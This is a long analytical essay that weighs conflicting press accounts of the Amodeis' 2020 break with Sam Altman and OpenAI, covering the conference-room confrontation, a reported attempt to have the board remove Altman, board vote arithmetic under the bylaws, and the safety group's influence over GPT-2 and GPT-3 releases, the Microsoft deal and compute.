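According to 龙's summary of Roose's reporting, Altman told Dario that Microsoft would not accept Dario's condition that it have no veto over a future acquisition of OpenAI. Farrow and Marantz write in the New Yorker that Altman agreed to Dario's demand about mergers and later denied that the contract contained a veto. Altman could have done all of these things at different stages of the negotiations. But if he did tell Dario about Microsoft's refusal, Dario knew his demand was in trouble earlier than the New Yorker account suggests, which makes Altman's later denial stranger.

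The accounts conflict more sharply on commercialisation. According to 龙, Roose reports that Dario resented the decision to commercialise OpenAI because the lab had set out to work without needing to generate financial returns. Dario told Fridman that his group had not left because of commercialisation. He may have disliked the decision but left for another reason, though he did not tell Fridman that he disliked it. His memo of late 2020 supports Roose's account.

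Another detail from Roose partly supports Dario. During GPT-3's private test, Dario asked Altman for the list of approved customers, and Altman sent him one. Dario later said he had discovered a longer list, which Altman had not mentioned. He was clearly taking part in the launch, as he told Fridman, and trying to find out who would get the model. The story also shows how a disagreement about selling GPT-3 could turn into one about honesty. It rests on Dario's word, and there may be an innocent explanation, such as names added to the list after Altman sent it.

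The notes and the interviews differ most on Altman himself. Dario privately thought that Altman was the problem, but for years he talked publicly about visions and principles and declined to discuss the people involved. A listener could have concluded that two groups of researchers had politely disagreed over method. Dario's answers to Fridman are a fair guide to what he wanted from an AI company, but they understate how personal the break was.

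### Altman, Brockman and the money at stake

Altman has said less about the causes of the split. His replies in 2026 were mostly about his honesty in general or Anthropic's behaviour since. In April, after an attack on his home that came days after the New Yorker article, he said on the podcast *Core Memory* that "the way Anthropic talks about OpenAI doesn't help". This neither confirms nor denies what Dario wrote in 2019. Brockman has disputed particular stories, such as the remark about money and power. He testified over two days in May, and KTVU's log records him discussing Musk, Microsoft's role and his own finances, but not his fight with the Amodeis. Readers therefore know Dario's side of the personal quarrel much better than Altman's or Brockman's, whose silence should not be taken as agreement.

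All of them have a great deal of money at stake. Ortutay and O'Brien expected the share offerings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company to be among the largest ever. Musk's lawyer put Brockman's stake in OpenAI at $30 billion. If investors believed that Altman had deceived his own head of research about a contract, they might reasonably wonder whether he was deceiving them too.

Anthropic's claim to be the safer company is more persuasive if its founders left OpenAI on principle than if they left after losing a struggle over jobs. Hagey reports that Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in its chatbot, without naming OpenAI. Dario had told Fridman that questions about who trusts whom were "profoundly uninteresting", but in a 2026 message to his staff he directly accused OpenAI of "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman".

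Dario also had a commercial interest in denying, in 2024, that he left OpenAI because it took a technology giant's money and sold products. By then Anthropic was selling its own models and had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, so he could hardly have said otherwise. His denials therefore need support from something other than his word. They have some support in the fact that he stayed at OpenAI after the Microsoft deal and helped with GPT-3's launch.

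It would be too cynical to treat everything Dario says as marketing. When one of Anthropic's directors suggested a campaign to make the public feel better about AI, he refused because the stakes were "more existential", according to The Information. Someone who cared only about the share price might have agreed, although gloomy warnings also suit Anthropic's image. 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026) reports that he later declined to take part in a New York Times profile, for which the paper interviewed his classmates, teachers, friends and colleagues while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Executives often say little before a share offering, on their lawyers' advice, so his refusal need not mean that he had anything to hide.

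## Reported attempts to limit or remove Altman

Early in 2020, a few months after promoting Dario Amodei, Altman accused Dario and Daniela of plotting against him, which they denied. Nearly four years later, the New York Times reported that a scientist who left to form Anthropic had asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out. If the report is right, the group tried and failed to get the board to remove Altman before it decided to leave. There is good evidence that Altman made the accusation but much weaker evidence that anyone tried to remove him, and OpenAI's 2020 board would have been unlikely to agree.

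### The confrontation in the conference room

In Hagey and Jin's account, which To Vima republished, Altman called the siblings into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. When they denied it, he said another top executive had told him. Daniela called in that executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

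Farrow and Marantz describe the same scene from Dario's notes, in a passage that thezvi quotes. In their version, Altman said he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that the siblings had been plotting a coup. Daniela "lost it" and brought in the executive, who denied having said anything. According to someone "briefed on the exchange", Altman then said, "I didn't even say that," and Daniela replied, "You just said that." Altman told the reporters that he remembered the meeting somewhat differently and had alleged only "political behavior".

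| Detail | Hagey and Jin | Farrow and Marantz | Altman's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman accused both siblings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The accusation | Getting colleagues to send the board negative feedback | Plotting a coup | "Political behavior" |
| He cited a senior executive as his source | Yes | Yes | No specific answer |
| Daniela brought in the executive, who contradicted him | Yes | Yes | No specific answer |
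| He then denied having said it | Yes | Yes, from a person briefed on the exchange | No specific answer |
| Both Amodeis shouted | Yes | Only that Daniela "lost it" | No specific answer |

According to the accounts, only four people were in the room. The Journal's sources may have been the Amodeis or friends they told, so both articles could rest on the same side's version. But Altman, who had no interest in supporting that version, confirms that he accused the siblings of something. Given his partial confirmation, two separate investigations and notes by one of the people present, the confrontation almost certainly happened, and only the wording of the accusation is still disputed.

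Altman may not have used the word "coup." Farrow and Marantz put quotation marks around "good authority" and "lost it" but not around the accusation of a coup, so the word could be Dario's summary or their own. If Altman had said something milder, he could have been objecting to the word rather than withdrawing the accusation when he said "I didn't even say that." That still wouldn't explain the executive's answer, because she should have recognised her own complaint whatever Altman called it.

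She may have been telling the truth, in which case Altman had invented his source or confused her with someone else. Or she may have complained to him privately but been unwilling to repeat the complaint in front of the Amodeis, in which case his sudden denial could have been a clumsy attempt to protect her. Neither pair of reporters names her or gives her side.

The alleged conduct would be more serious if it was a "coup" than if it was "negative feedback". A board that can dismiss the chief executive needs to hear what his staff think of him, and employees who tell it are doing nothing wrong. But OpenAI reported having no written whistleblower policy in the nonprofit's annual tax filing for 2020, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. Staff with a complaint about Altman therefore had to approach directors informally, as they would have if they were plotting to remove him.

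Altman also had reason to be suspicious because one of the directors was married to Daniela Amodei. Anything she said at home about work could reach the board even if no one was plotting.

Altman may have been partly right, because Hao reports that Dario and others in the safety group had complained about him to individual directors. This is consistent with the denial in the Journal's account, since the siblings denied encouraging colleagues to complain, and Dario could have spoken only for himself. But if those conversations had begun before Altman made the accusation, it can't have come as a complete surprise to Dario.

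### The New York Times report

In November 2023, days after the board dismissed Altman, the New York Times compared Sutskever's frustration with him to an earlier case, in a passage Willison quotes. Citing three people familiar with the attempt, the newspaper reported that another "senior A.I. scientist", who left to form Anthropic, had gone to the board with other researchers "to try to push Mr. Altman out", and that they "gave up and departed" after failing.

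It didn't name the scientist in that passage. Dario fits the description best, though several of Anthropic's other founders were scientists too.

The claim has three sources, more than many claims about the split. But someone "familiar with" an attempt could be a director who heard the request or an employee who heard about it from a friend. The passage also dates the departure to 2021, at least a few weeks late. The error is minor and may be the reporters' rather than their sources', but it is a reason to be less confident in the details.

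The timing of the article gave people reasons to exaggerate. De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023), in *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*, reported that investors were trying to bring Altman back the day after his dismissal. His supporters could have used the story of an earlier attempt to remove him to suggest that safety-minded colleagues had been working against him for years, and the directors' supporters could have used it to show that their complaints about him were not new. An attempt to remove him would have served either purpose better than a series of complaints.

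A public denial from Anthropic or the Amodeis is hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that the reports are true, since Anthropic had nothing to gain by discussing whether its founders had tried to remove a competitor's chief executive.

There is also little corroboration. Hagey and Jin, who interviewed people on both sides more than two years later, describe no request for Altman's dismissal, although one would have fit well with their account of a power struggle. Hao's report of talks with individual directors supports part of the claim, that members of the group complained to the board about Altman. The evidence for the more serious part, that they asked the board to remove him, is the Times's three anonymous sources.

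In his private notes, Dario blamed OpenAI's problems on Altman personally, so he probably wanted a different chief executive. Sutskever reached a similar view in 2023 and took his case to the board. Fortune (2025), citing an article by Hao, quotes him as saying that Altman shouldn't have "the finger on the button for AGI". The similarity makes the Times report plausible, but it doesn't establish that Dario acted on his opinion in the same way.

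### Reconciling the report with the denial

The Amodeis' denial and the Times report could both be true if they refer to different times. The siblings denied plotting in early 2020. The Times reports that the researchers left after their attempt failed, which suggests the attempt came in the second half of the year. The peer reviews and the sale of access to GPT-3 gave the group new grievances between those dates, so the siblings may have told the truth in the conference room and changed their minds later. Altman's accusation could even have encouraged them, because they would have had less to lose by attempting a coup if he already suspected them of one. However, the Times passage gives no date for the approach to the board, which weakens this explanation.

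Supposing that the two accounts concern different people does less to reconcile them. Daniela was a manager, so the Times's "other researchers" might not include her, and she could truthfully have denied a plot she had no part in. This explanation works for Dario only if the unnamed scientist was one of his colleagues, and a colleague who led such a mission would almost certainly have told him about it.

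A more likely explanation is that people used different words for the same conduct. A researcher might tell a director that Altman deceives his colleagues and that AGI would be dangerous in his hands, without asking for his dismissal. The director might well remember this as a request to dismiss Altman, because it is a strong argument for doing so. Versions of the conference-room story differ in a similar way, describing the same accusation as one of soliciting feedback, plotting a coup or political behaviour.

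The Times's sources may also have relied on Altman's version of events. If they had heard in 2020 that he suspected the Amodeis of plotting, they might have remembered the plot as a fact three years later. Their statements would then repeat his accusation rather than provide independent evidence for it. Readers can't rule this out without knowing who the three people were.

The siblings may also have lied to Altman. Their denial is weak evidence of innocence, because people plotting against their boss would have denied it just as firmly.

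Board minutes could show whether the directors formally voted on Altman, since OpenAI stated in its tax filing that it had documented its board meetings during 2020. Hagey and Jin had access to the contents of at least one email that Altman sent to the directors, yet they mention no such vote. But an attempt could have failed before reaching a vote. A few private conversations might have been enough to show the researchers that the directors would not act.

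Dario and some of his colleagues probably complained to directors about Altman, and it is plausible that they wanted him dismissed. It has not been proven that they explicitly asked for his dismissal.

### Dario's terms for staying

Towards the end of 2020, as a group formed around Dario to start a new company, Altman went to Dario's house and asked him to stay at OpenAI. Dario said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

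The story comes from Hagey and Jin, who don't identify their source for a conversation that may have had only two participants, and who print no reply from Altman. Sutskever testified that he recalled Dario wanting to run all research and have Brockman fired, which is broadly consistent with the story, but Sutskever was unsure of the exact conditions. The demand is therefore less well supported than the confrontation. It is better supported than the alleged request for Altman's dismissal, because it fits what Dario had asked for before and doesn't conflict with anything he is known to have said.

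Since November 2019 Dario had reported to Altman. OpenAI's early bylaws, which it attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's attorney general, made the president its chief executive. Subject to the board, he would "generally supervise, direct, and control the business and other officers". If Dario had answered directly to the board, OpenAI would in effect have had two chief executives. Altman would have had to persuade the directors before dismissing Dario or overruling him on which models to train. Altman would still have been in charge of raising money and selling products, but the products came out of the research, so Dario could have delayed a launch by declining to hand over a model.

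Reporting directly to the board would have left Dario almost free to do as he liked, because the directors would have struggled to check him. According to the 2020 tax filing, Hoffman, Karnofsky, D'Angelo and McCauley each spent an average of three hours a week on OpenAI, and Zilis spent ten. Internal auditors often bypass the chief executive and report to a committee of directors so that their boss can't suppress an unwelcome finding, and Dario could have argued that dangerous technology needs the same protection. But he wanted to run the research himself, not check other people's work as an auditor does.

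Dario's two conditions were also hard to reconcile. He would have answered to a board of eight that included Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, whom he refused to work with. The conditions make more sense if Dario expected Brockman to leave both his job and his board seat. Altman couldn't have promised that, since the bylaws required a majority to remove a director. If he had tried, Brockman and Sutskever could have asked him to resign under their informal pact.

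Dario may not have wanted Altman to accept his terms. Colleagues were ready to follow him to a new company, so he could turn Altman down by setting terms that no chief executive would accept. The terms still indicate how his position had changed. In 2018 he had insisted that Brockman and Sutskever not be in charge, and in 2019 he had settled for working directly under Altman, but by the end of 2020 he would not work under Altman either.

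In the Journal's account, Dario Amodei demanded to report directly to the board but did not ask Altman to step down. This demand neither confirms nor refutes the Times report that he had tried to persuade the directors to dismiss Altman. It seems odd that he would want to report to directors he had failed to persuade, but reporting to them would have been the closest remaining alternative to removing Altman.

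### Counting the votes

Dario had no seat on the board. He needed a majority of its directors to get Altman dismissed or to win a direct reporting line against Altman's wishes. OpenAI reported eight voting directors at the end of 2020 and classed four as independent. It didn't say which four, but they were presumably the unpaid outsiders, since it paid the fifth outsider, Zilis, $200,000 that year. Loeber lists the same eight directors.

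| Director | Position | Likely vote on removing Altman in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | President of OpenAI | Against |
| Greg Brockman | Chief technology officer | Against; Dario wanted him out as well |
| Ilya Sutskever | Head of research | Probably against; he thought Dario's conditions unfair |
| Holden Karnofsky | Head of Open Philanthropy | Probably for, if he could vote; Daniela's husband |
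| Tasha McCauley | Outside director | Possibly for; De Vynck and colleagues link her to the AI safety movement |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Unclear; he helped dismiss Altman in 2023 |
| Reid Hoffman | Investor and co-founder of LinkedIn | Probably against; he was also a director of Microsoft |
| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Musk's company Neuralink | Unclear |

These are guesses based on the directors' positions and later conduct. No one has published a vote or a reliable count of opinions from 2020. Hoffman in particular might have surprised both sides, but as a Microsoft director he had a reason to avoid a leadership crisis at a laboratory in which Microsoft had just invested $1 billion.

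Under the bylaws, the board could remove any officer with or without cause, subject to the officer's contract. A quorum was a majority of the directors in office, and a decision required a majority of those present. If all eight directors attended, removing Altman took five votes, and a 4–4 tie left him in place. Because the majority was based on everyone present, a director who attended and abstained had the same effect as one who voted against removal.

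These bylaws date from January 2016 and allow no more than seven directors. OpenAI had eight in 2020, so it had presumably amended them, and it may have changed other rules at the same time. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* confirms that the 2016 rules let a majority add or remove directors. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) summarizes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and Musk's paid expert witness. Schizer found that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025, when OpenAI raised the threshold to two-thirds of the for-profit company's nonemployee directors. A newsletter's summary of a paid witness's analysis is not strong evidence, but it agrees with the 2016 bylaws.

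With Altman, Brockman and Sutskever opposed, the group needed the votes of all five outside directors. It could probably rely on Karnofsky and had some hope of winning McCauley's support. It would also have had to win over D'Angelo, Hoffman and Zilis, and any one of them could have saved Altman by voting no or abstaining.

Karnofsky's vote was also open to challenge. He would have been judging a dispute between his wife and her boss, and if the directors had chosen Dario as the new chief executive, Karnofsky would have helped promote his brother-in-law. OpenAI had a written conflict-of-interest policy and told the tax authorities that it enforced the policy consistently. In the same filing, it reported no family ties among its directors, officers and key employees. That answer could be accurate, because the filing lists neither Amodei in any of those roles at the nonprofit, but the filing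 therefore did not show the closest family connection between the board and the staff.

If Karnofsky had left the room, seven directors would have remained and removal would have taken four votes, so the group would have needed all four other outsiders. If he had stayed and abstained, removal would have taken five votes, and only four would have been available. His conflict therefore deprived the group of its safest vote without making the rest of the task any easier.

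Altman also had a conflict of interest, since the vote would have been about his job. The 2016 bylaws contain no rule against an officer voting on his own removal, though the separate conflict policy might have included one. If Altman had recused himself and Karnofsky had not, the votes of four of the five outsiders would have been enough to remove him. But the board seems unlikely to have accepted an arrangement that excluded Altman and let his accusers' relative vote.

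OpenAI's rule on financial conflicts of interest offered another possible way to remove Altman. In 2019, OpenAI promised that directors with stakes in its capped-profit partnership wouldn't vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In a 2020 filing with California, it stated that its officers and a minority of its directors held such stakes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were officers as well as directors, so they were probably that minority. If the board had applied the rule to a dismissal and the three men had stayed away, the five outside directors could have formed a quorum and removed Altman with three votes. But Altman could have argued that the rule didn't apply because a dispute about his management wasn't a conflict between profit and mission.

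There were practical obstacles too. Employees couldn't call a board meeting. Only the president or two directors acting together could call a special one, so Karnofsky would have needed another director to join him. Every director, including Altman, was entitled to at least 48 hours' notice of the date, place and time, though the notice didn't have to give the purpose. Altman was good at persuading people and could have used those two days to talk to the undecided directors.

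Losing would have been risky because the directors were also the nonprofit's legal members, and in that capacity a majority could remove a colleague from the board without cause, even in writing and without a meeting. Five signatures could have removed Karnofsky, the Amodeis' closest ally on the board. His position was already weaker because the three-year grant through which he got his seat had ended in March 2020, and the bylaws required annual elections.

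The count may have been slightly different at the time of the conference-room quarrel. Sue Yoon's LinkedIn profile, which Loeber consulted, dates her departure from the board to November 2019. If her seat stayed empty for a while before Zilis filled it, the board had seven members and removal required four votes. The group would still have needed the votes of all four outsiders.

Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley, three of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, were already on the board in 2020. The fourth, Helen Toner, later took over Karnofsky's seat. Even if Sutskever had already turned against Altman in 2020 and Karnofsky had voted as Toner later did, the group would have had only four of eight votes. By November 2023, Hoffman and Zilis had left and the board was down to six members, so four votes were enough to remove him.

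## What the group won and lost: decisions, posts and resources

The safety group's strength is better measured by how often it got its way on decisions it cared about than by whether it could remove Altman. It never had the votes to remove him, but a group can influence a company without that power. Nine decisions are relevant, most of them made between early 2019 and December 2020, and documents from the time confirm the outcomes of most of them.

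### Five tests of influence

The group could have had influence through control of research, senior posts, computing power and staff, binding limits on deals and releases, or access to the board. A limit counts as binding if Altman couldn't set it aside on his own, so contract terms and board rules qualify but his promises don't.

A group can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. The newsletter Big Technology reported in a 2025 profile that Dario Amodei led the development of OpenAI's models but did not control releases, deployment, personnel or the company's public image. "Many of those things," he said, "are not things that you control just by training the models."

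The group was winning if it did increasingly well on these tests during 2019 and 2020. It was losing if it still had a say but OpenAI increasingly decided against it. It was marginalized if its members kept their jobs and titles but could no longer change the decisions they cared about.

Limits on releases matter most here because Dario planned to build models quickly but release them slowly. A promotion or a bigger share of the computing power could help him do that only if he also had a say in what happened to the finished model.

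### Nine decisions

In the table, the evidence is "strong" if a document from the time confirms the outcome, and "fair" if the account depends on unnamed sources but fits other known facts.

| Date | Decision | What the group wanted | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 or 2019 | Who works on the language project | To keep Brockman off it | He stayed off it | Fair: Hagey and Jin's unnamed sources |
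| February to November 2019 | Release of GPT-2 | To delay the full model while researchers studied the risks | OpenAI released it in four steps | Strong: public announcements |
| March 2019 | Capped-profit company | Karnofsky thought it undervalued the nonprofit; the others' views are unclear | The board approved it | Strong on the outcome; conflicting on Karnofsky's vote |
| June and July 2019 | Microsoft's terms | No power for Microsoft to block mergers | Microsoft kept that power | Strong on the contract; Dario's notes on the quarrel |
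| November 2019 | Dario's promotion | The post of vice president of research | Altman agreed | Strong: Altman's email to the board |
| 2019 to 2020 | Training of GPT-3 | To build it at full size in one step | OpenAI did so | Strong on the outcome; Hao's interviews on the debate |
| June 2020 | Launch of the API | A later launch with tighter controls | OpenAI went ahead, with some controls | Strong on the launch; Hao's interviews on the objections |
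| September 2020 | GPT-3 licence for Microsoft | Unknown | Microsoft got the licence | Strong on the licence; none on the group's view |
| Late 2020 | Dario's reporting line | To report directly to the board | He left without it | Fair: Hagey and Jin's unnamed sources |

The group won the decisions about who built the models and how large they were. It lost the dispute over the terms of the Microsoft deal, and the one board member related to someone in the group failed to stop the creation of the capped-profit company. The releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3 are harder to classify as wins or losses.

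In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. Both Amodeis and Clark were among the seven people who signed the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which cited the Charter as a reason for caution. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, while outside researchers studied how convincing the text was and whether extremists could use the model to write propaganda. It released the full model in November, after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

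MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought the delay a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. It probably held few experts back, since by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. OpenAI also gave up little by delaying, because no customers were waiting for a language model. The group could evidently shape release policy in 2019, but it had not yet had to do so with money at stake.

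In June 2020, OpenAI announced its API as a way to help pay for its mission and to learn how people would use AI in the real world (OpenAI, 2020). Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder signed the announcement, and nobody from the Amodeis' group did. This may only reflect who had built the product. Still, different people explained OpenAI's release policy in 2020 than in 2019.

The launch did include controls that a cautious group might have wanted. OpenAI began with a private beta, required customers' applications to pass a review before going live, and promised to cut off anyone who used the model for spam, harassment or radicalisation. Reviewers asked how open-ended an application was, because a tool that lets anyone generate unlimited text is easier to misuse. OpenAI also did not release GPT-3's weights, although it had published GPT-2's only seven months earlier. Without a list of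 the tighter controls the group had asked for, it is impossible to tell whether any of these were concessions.

On 22 September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products and services. Microsoft called the licence exclusive, but OpenAI did not use that word in its announcement. Other companies kept their access through the API, so the exclusivity must have concerned something that API customers didn't get. OpenAI did not mention any review of Microsoft's products like the one its API customers had to pass. If there was none, Microsoft could use GPT-3 outside the controls that OpenAI applied to everyone else.

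According to Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, Brockman said when Microsoft invested that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", and that if licensing something was contrary to the mission, "we won't do it". By that account, OpenAI was free to refuse the licence, and the group could have argued against it. But Brockman's assurance was not binding, because the leaders who wanted Microsoft's money would also have judged whether a licence was contrary to the mission.

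The licence shouldn't count as one of the group's defeats without evidence that the group opposed it. The group probably disliked the licence, given its alarm in 2019 at how much technology Altman had promised Microsoft. Although OpenAI made Dario's departure public about three months after the licence, Hagey and Jin don't mention the licence in their article, and Dario has denied that he left over Microsoft or commercialisation.

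The group had better access to the board than most employees do, but rarely gained anything from it. Daniela was married to one director, Dario spoke privately to others, and another, Tasha McCauley, commented on a draft of the GPT-2 announcement. The group's position with the board could easily have weakened. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft was entitled to a board seat, which it had not yet taken.

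### Research, computing power and staff

The group was strongest in research. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured the benefits of building larger models. Each doubling of the number of parameters cut a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 5%, provided that it had enough data and training. The paper also found that a lab with ten times as much computing power should make its model about five times as large but train it on only about twice as much text. These results gave scientific support to Dario's wish to put most new computing power into larger models.

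Five of the paper's ten authors later left OpenAI for Anthropic, including Kaplan and McCandlish, who had led the research, and Dario, whom the paper credits with "guidance throughout the project".

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May. The model was ten times as large as any earlier model of its kind. Eight of the paper's 31 authors, including Dario, left OpenAI around the same time. Brown and Mann, two of the four lead authors, were among them. The group therefore led much of this research but made up a minority of the people doing it. Alec Radford, another author, is not among the known departures. Brockman is not an author of either paper, which fits the account that the Amodeis kept him off the language project.

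Dario Amodei says on his website that he "led the development" of GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas OpenAI credited him with "collaborating with the team" to build them when it announced his departure.

Big Technology reported that OpenAI gave Dario between 50% and 60% of its computing power for GPT-3, a project that cost tens of millions of dollars. The newsletter gives no source for the percentage. It interviewed Dario and his friends, colleagues and competitors, so the number may have come from someone with an interest in making his role look large.

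A later safety team got a much smaller share of OpenAI's computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its "superalignment" team, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that it received between 1% and 2%. The researchers believed OpenAI was reserving better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. Dario most likely got more because Altman and Brockman wanted GPT-3 for reasons of their own, so his share was partly a sign that he and OpenAI's other leaders wanted the same thing.

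It is harder to establish how much of the safety and policy staff left with him. In March 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees working on capabilities, safety and policy, but it didn't give a figure for each area. Commenters in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a forum thread, pieced together the departures partly from Twitter announcements and LinkedIn profiles. Besides Dario, they named nine people who went on to Anthropic: Daniela, Clark, Brown, McCandlish, Mann, Chris Olah, Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. Kaplan, whom they didn't mention, brings the total to eleven.

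That is close to Hagey and Jin's count. According to the LinkedIn profiles, Daniela left in December, Joseph in January and Askell in February.

Eleven people would have been about a tenth of OpenAI's staff in March 2019, and a smaller share if it had grown since. But eight of the eleven had co-written the GPT-3 paper, so OpenAI lost some of the people who knew most about its most important model. It was also losing safety researchers who were not part of the Amodeis' venture. Geoffrey Irving had gone to DeepMind in 2019, and Paul Christiano announced his departure soon after Dario's. One commenter wondered what research was left at OpenAI on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

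Some of OpenAI's safety work survived. The commenters did not name Miles Brundage, who had signed both of OpenAI's announcements about GPT-2 in the first half of 2019. Jan Leike joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao writes that the growing AI safety movement "restocked" OpenAI's safety staff and also supplied Anthropic with recruits. At the top of the company, however, safety became part of an executive job that also covered products. When Murati took charge of research, products and partnerships, Altman called making AI safer "a key part of Mira's new role".

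### Gaining, losing or already marginalized

In research, the group seemed to be gaining ground until it left. Dario rose to vice president, and OpenAI put most of its computing power behind his plan for GPT-3. He also spoke for the project in public. According to Big Technology, he had been restrained about GPT-2 but gushed about GPT-3, telling the New York Times that it had an "emergent quality".

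These victories were mostly over other researchers. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all agreed with Dario on GPT-3, so its training is poor evidence of what he could achieve when they disagreed with him. Success may even have hurt the group, because a better model was worth more to Microsoft and to paying customers, so OpenAI had more to lose by holding it back.

The decisions about commerce support the view that the group was losing. In July 2019 OpenAI was still reluctant to build a product because, according to a statement Willison reproduced, "that would mean changing our focus". Eleven months later it launched one, and three months after that it licensed the underlying model to Microsoft. Over the same period the group lost the fight over mergers and then, if Hao is right, most of its arguments about controls on GPT-3. Hao, Hagey and Jin describe no case in which the group regained a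 limit it had lost.

However, the group may not have opposed every step in this sequence. Dario says he helped to sell GPT-3, and he thought a quarter of an ideal AI company's work should be commercial. OpenAI also guarded GPT-3's weights more closely than GPT-2's, so anyone who worried mainly about strangers copying and altering a model had less to fear from OpenAI in June 2020 than in November 2019. The company had become more cautious on that issue even as it became more commercial, but nobody outside it knows how much of the caution was due to the Amodeis.

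The case that the group was already marginalized depends on Altman's promises, especially the one about mergers. If his agreement didn't bind him, the group could win an argument with him and still change nothing. The group included two vice presidents, yet Clark told Big Technology that it spent half its time "trying to convince other people of views that we held" and only the other half on work.

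The group did have some influence. Its members probably wouldn't have spent half their time trying to persuade people if they had no hope of succeeding, and Altman kept some of his promises. Brockman stayed off the language project, and Dario got the title he asked for. Altman could grant these things himself, but he could keep his promise about mergers only if Microsoft accepted it, and insisting might have cost OpenAI $1 billion. The group's influence seems to have been weakest where an investor's money was involved, which was a serious weakness for people who wanted to restrain a company that needed billions. If Hao is right that the group's objections to the API changed little, "marginalized" better describes its position on releases after June 2020.

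### Two sources of bias

Most of what is known about the group's arguments comes from people who left. Dario wrote the private notes, Clark spoke to reporters under his own name, and Hao quotes others who went with them. They have reasons to exaggerate both their role in GPT-3 and how much OpenAI's leaders ignored their warnings, because Anthropic sells language models and markets itself as safer. Together, these claims would mean that the group got its way on research but on little else.

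That description may be accurate, but it is also the one most favorable to Anthropic, so it needs support from documents. The papers confirm the group's role in research, and court records confirm Microsoft's veto. Accounts of what the group asked for before OpenAI launched the API still rest on memory.

Some of Dario's colleagues at OpenAI thought his long memos about values and technology were heavy-handed, according to Big Technology, and some of them saw his focus on safety as a way to take control of the whole company. If many people felt this way, the group may have lost some arguments because colleagues distrusted its motives, whatever they thought about the risks.

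An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter in 2025 that the company's choices on partnerships, releases and funding had since become standard in the industry, "including at Anthropic". The point about Anthropic is fair, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its own API. But the argument is a weaker defence of what OpenAI did in 2020, because OpenAI helped create the standard its competitors later followed.

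The other problem is hindsight, which can make Dario's November 2019 promotion look like an empty title because readers know he left in December 2020. An observer at the end of January 2020 would have had little reason to see it that way. OpenAI had just completed the staged release of GPT-2 as planned, Dario had become vice president, and his colleagues had published the scaling laws. The merger veto was a clear defeat, but the public didn't know about it. By the end of September, after the API launch and the Microsoft licence, the same observer would have been more pessimistic about the group's prospects. Even then, Dario might have stayed to fight over the next model.

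The provision ending Microsoft's access at AGI was still in force when the group left, and its members had to judge OpenAI by what it had done by then. Willison concludes that the provision disappeared in April 2026, but its disappearance does not prove that OpenAI's safeguards were always worthless.

### Leaving from a position of strength

Even an influential group will leave a company if it expects to do better elsewhere, and the safety group had unusually good alternatives. Its departure therefore doesn't prove that it had lost influence at OpenAI.

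The group knew how to build large language models, which few people did at the time, and its members were used to working together. It could also raise money. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had talked about technology with Dario while he was still at OpenAI, and became one of Anthropic's first investors. Schmidt told Big Technology that an investor has "essentially no data" at such an early stage and must decide based on the people. Dario's pitch was that his team had the talent to build leading models at a tenth of the usual cost.

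Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million. Several early investors were effective altruists, a circle the siblings knew well through Karnofsky. One of them, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud, reportedly invested $500 million from his cryptocurrency exchange for 13.56% of the company.

The group couldn't count on all this in late 2020. Its members were giving up access to Microsoft's supercomputer for a start-up that met entirely on Zoom at first and soon had 15 to 20 employees. Even the $124 million was only about an eighth of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. In return, they gained control over releases, deployment, personnel and public image, which Dario had not controlled at OpenAI. That lack of control explains why the group wanted to leave better than its strength does, though its strength made leaving possible.

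Good prospects elsewhere should also have given the group more power inside OpenAI, since a boss has reason to give way to people who can credibly threaten to leave. Such a threat may have helped to stop the plan to sell AGI to governments in 2017, but in late 2020 it did not get Dario the reporting line he wanted. Altman may have thought Dario was asking for too much, or that OpenAI could manage without him.
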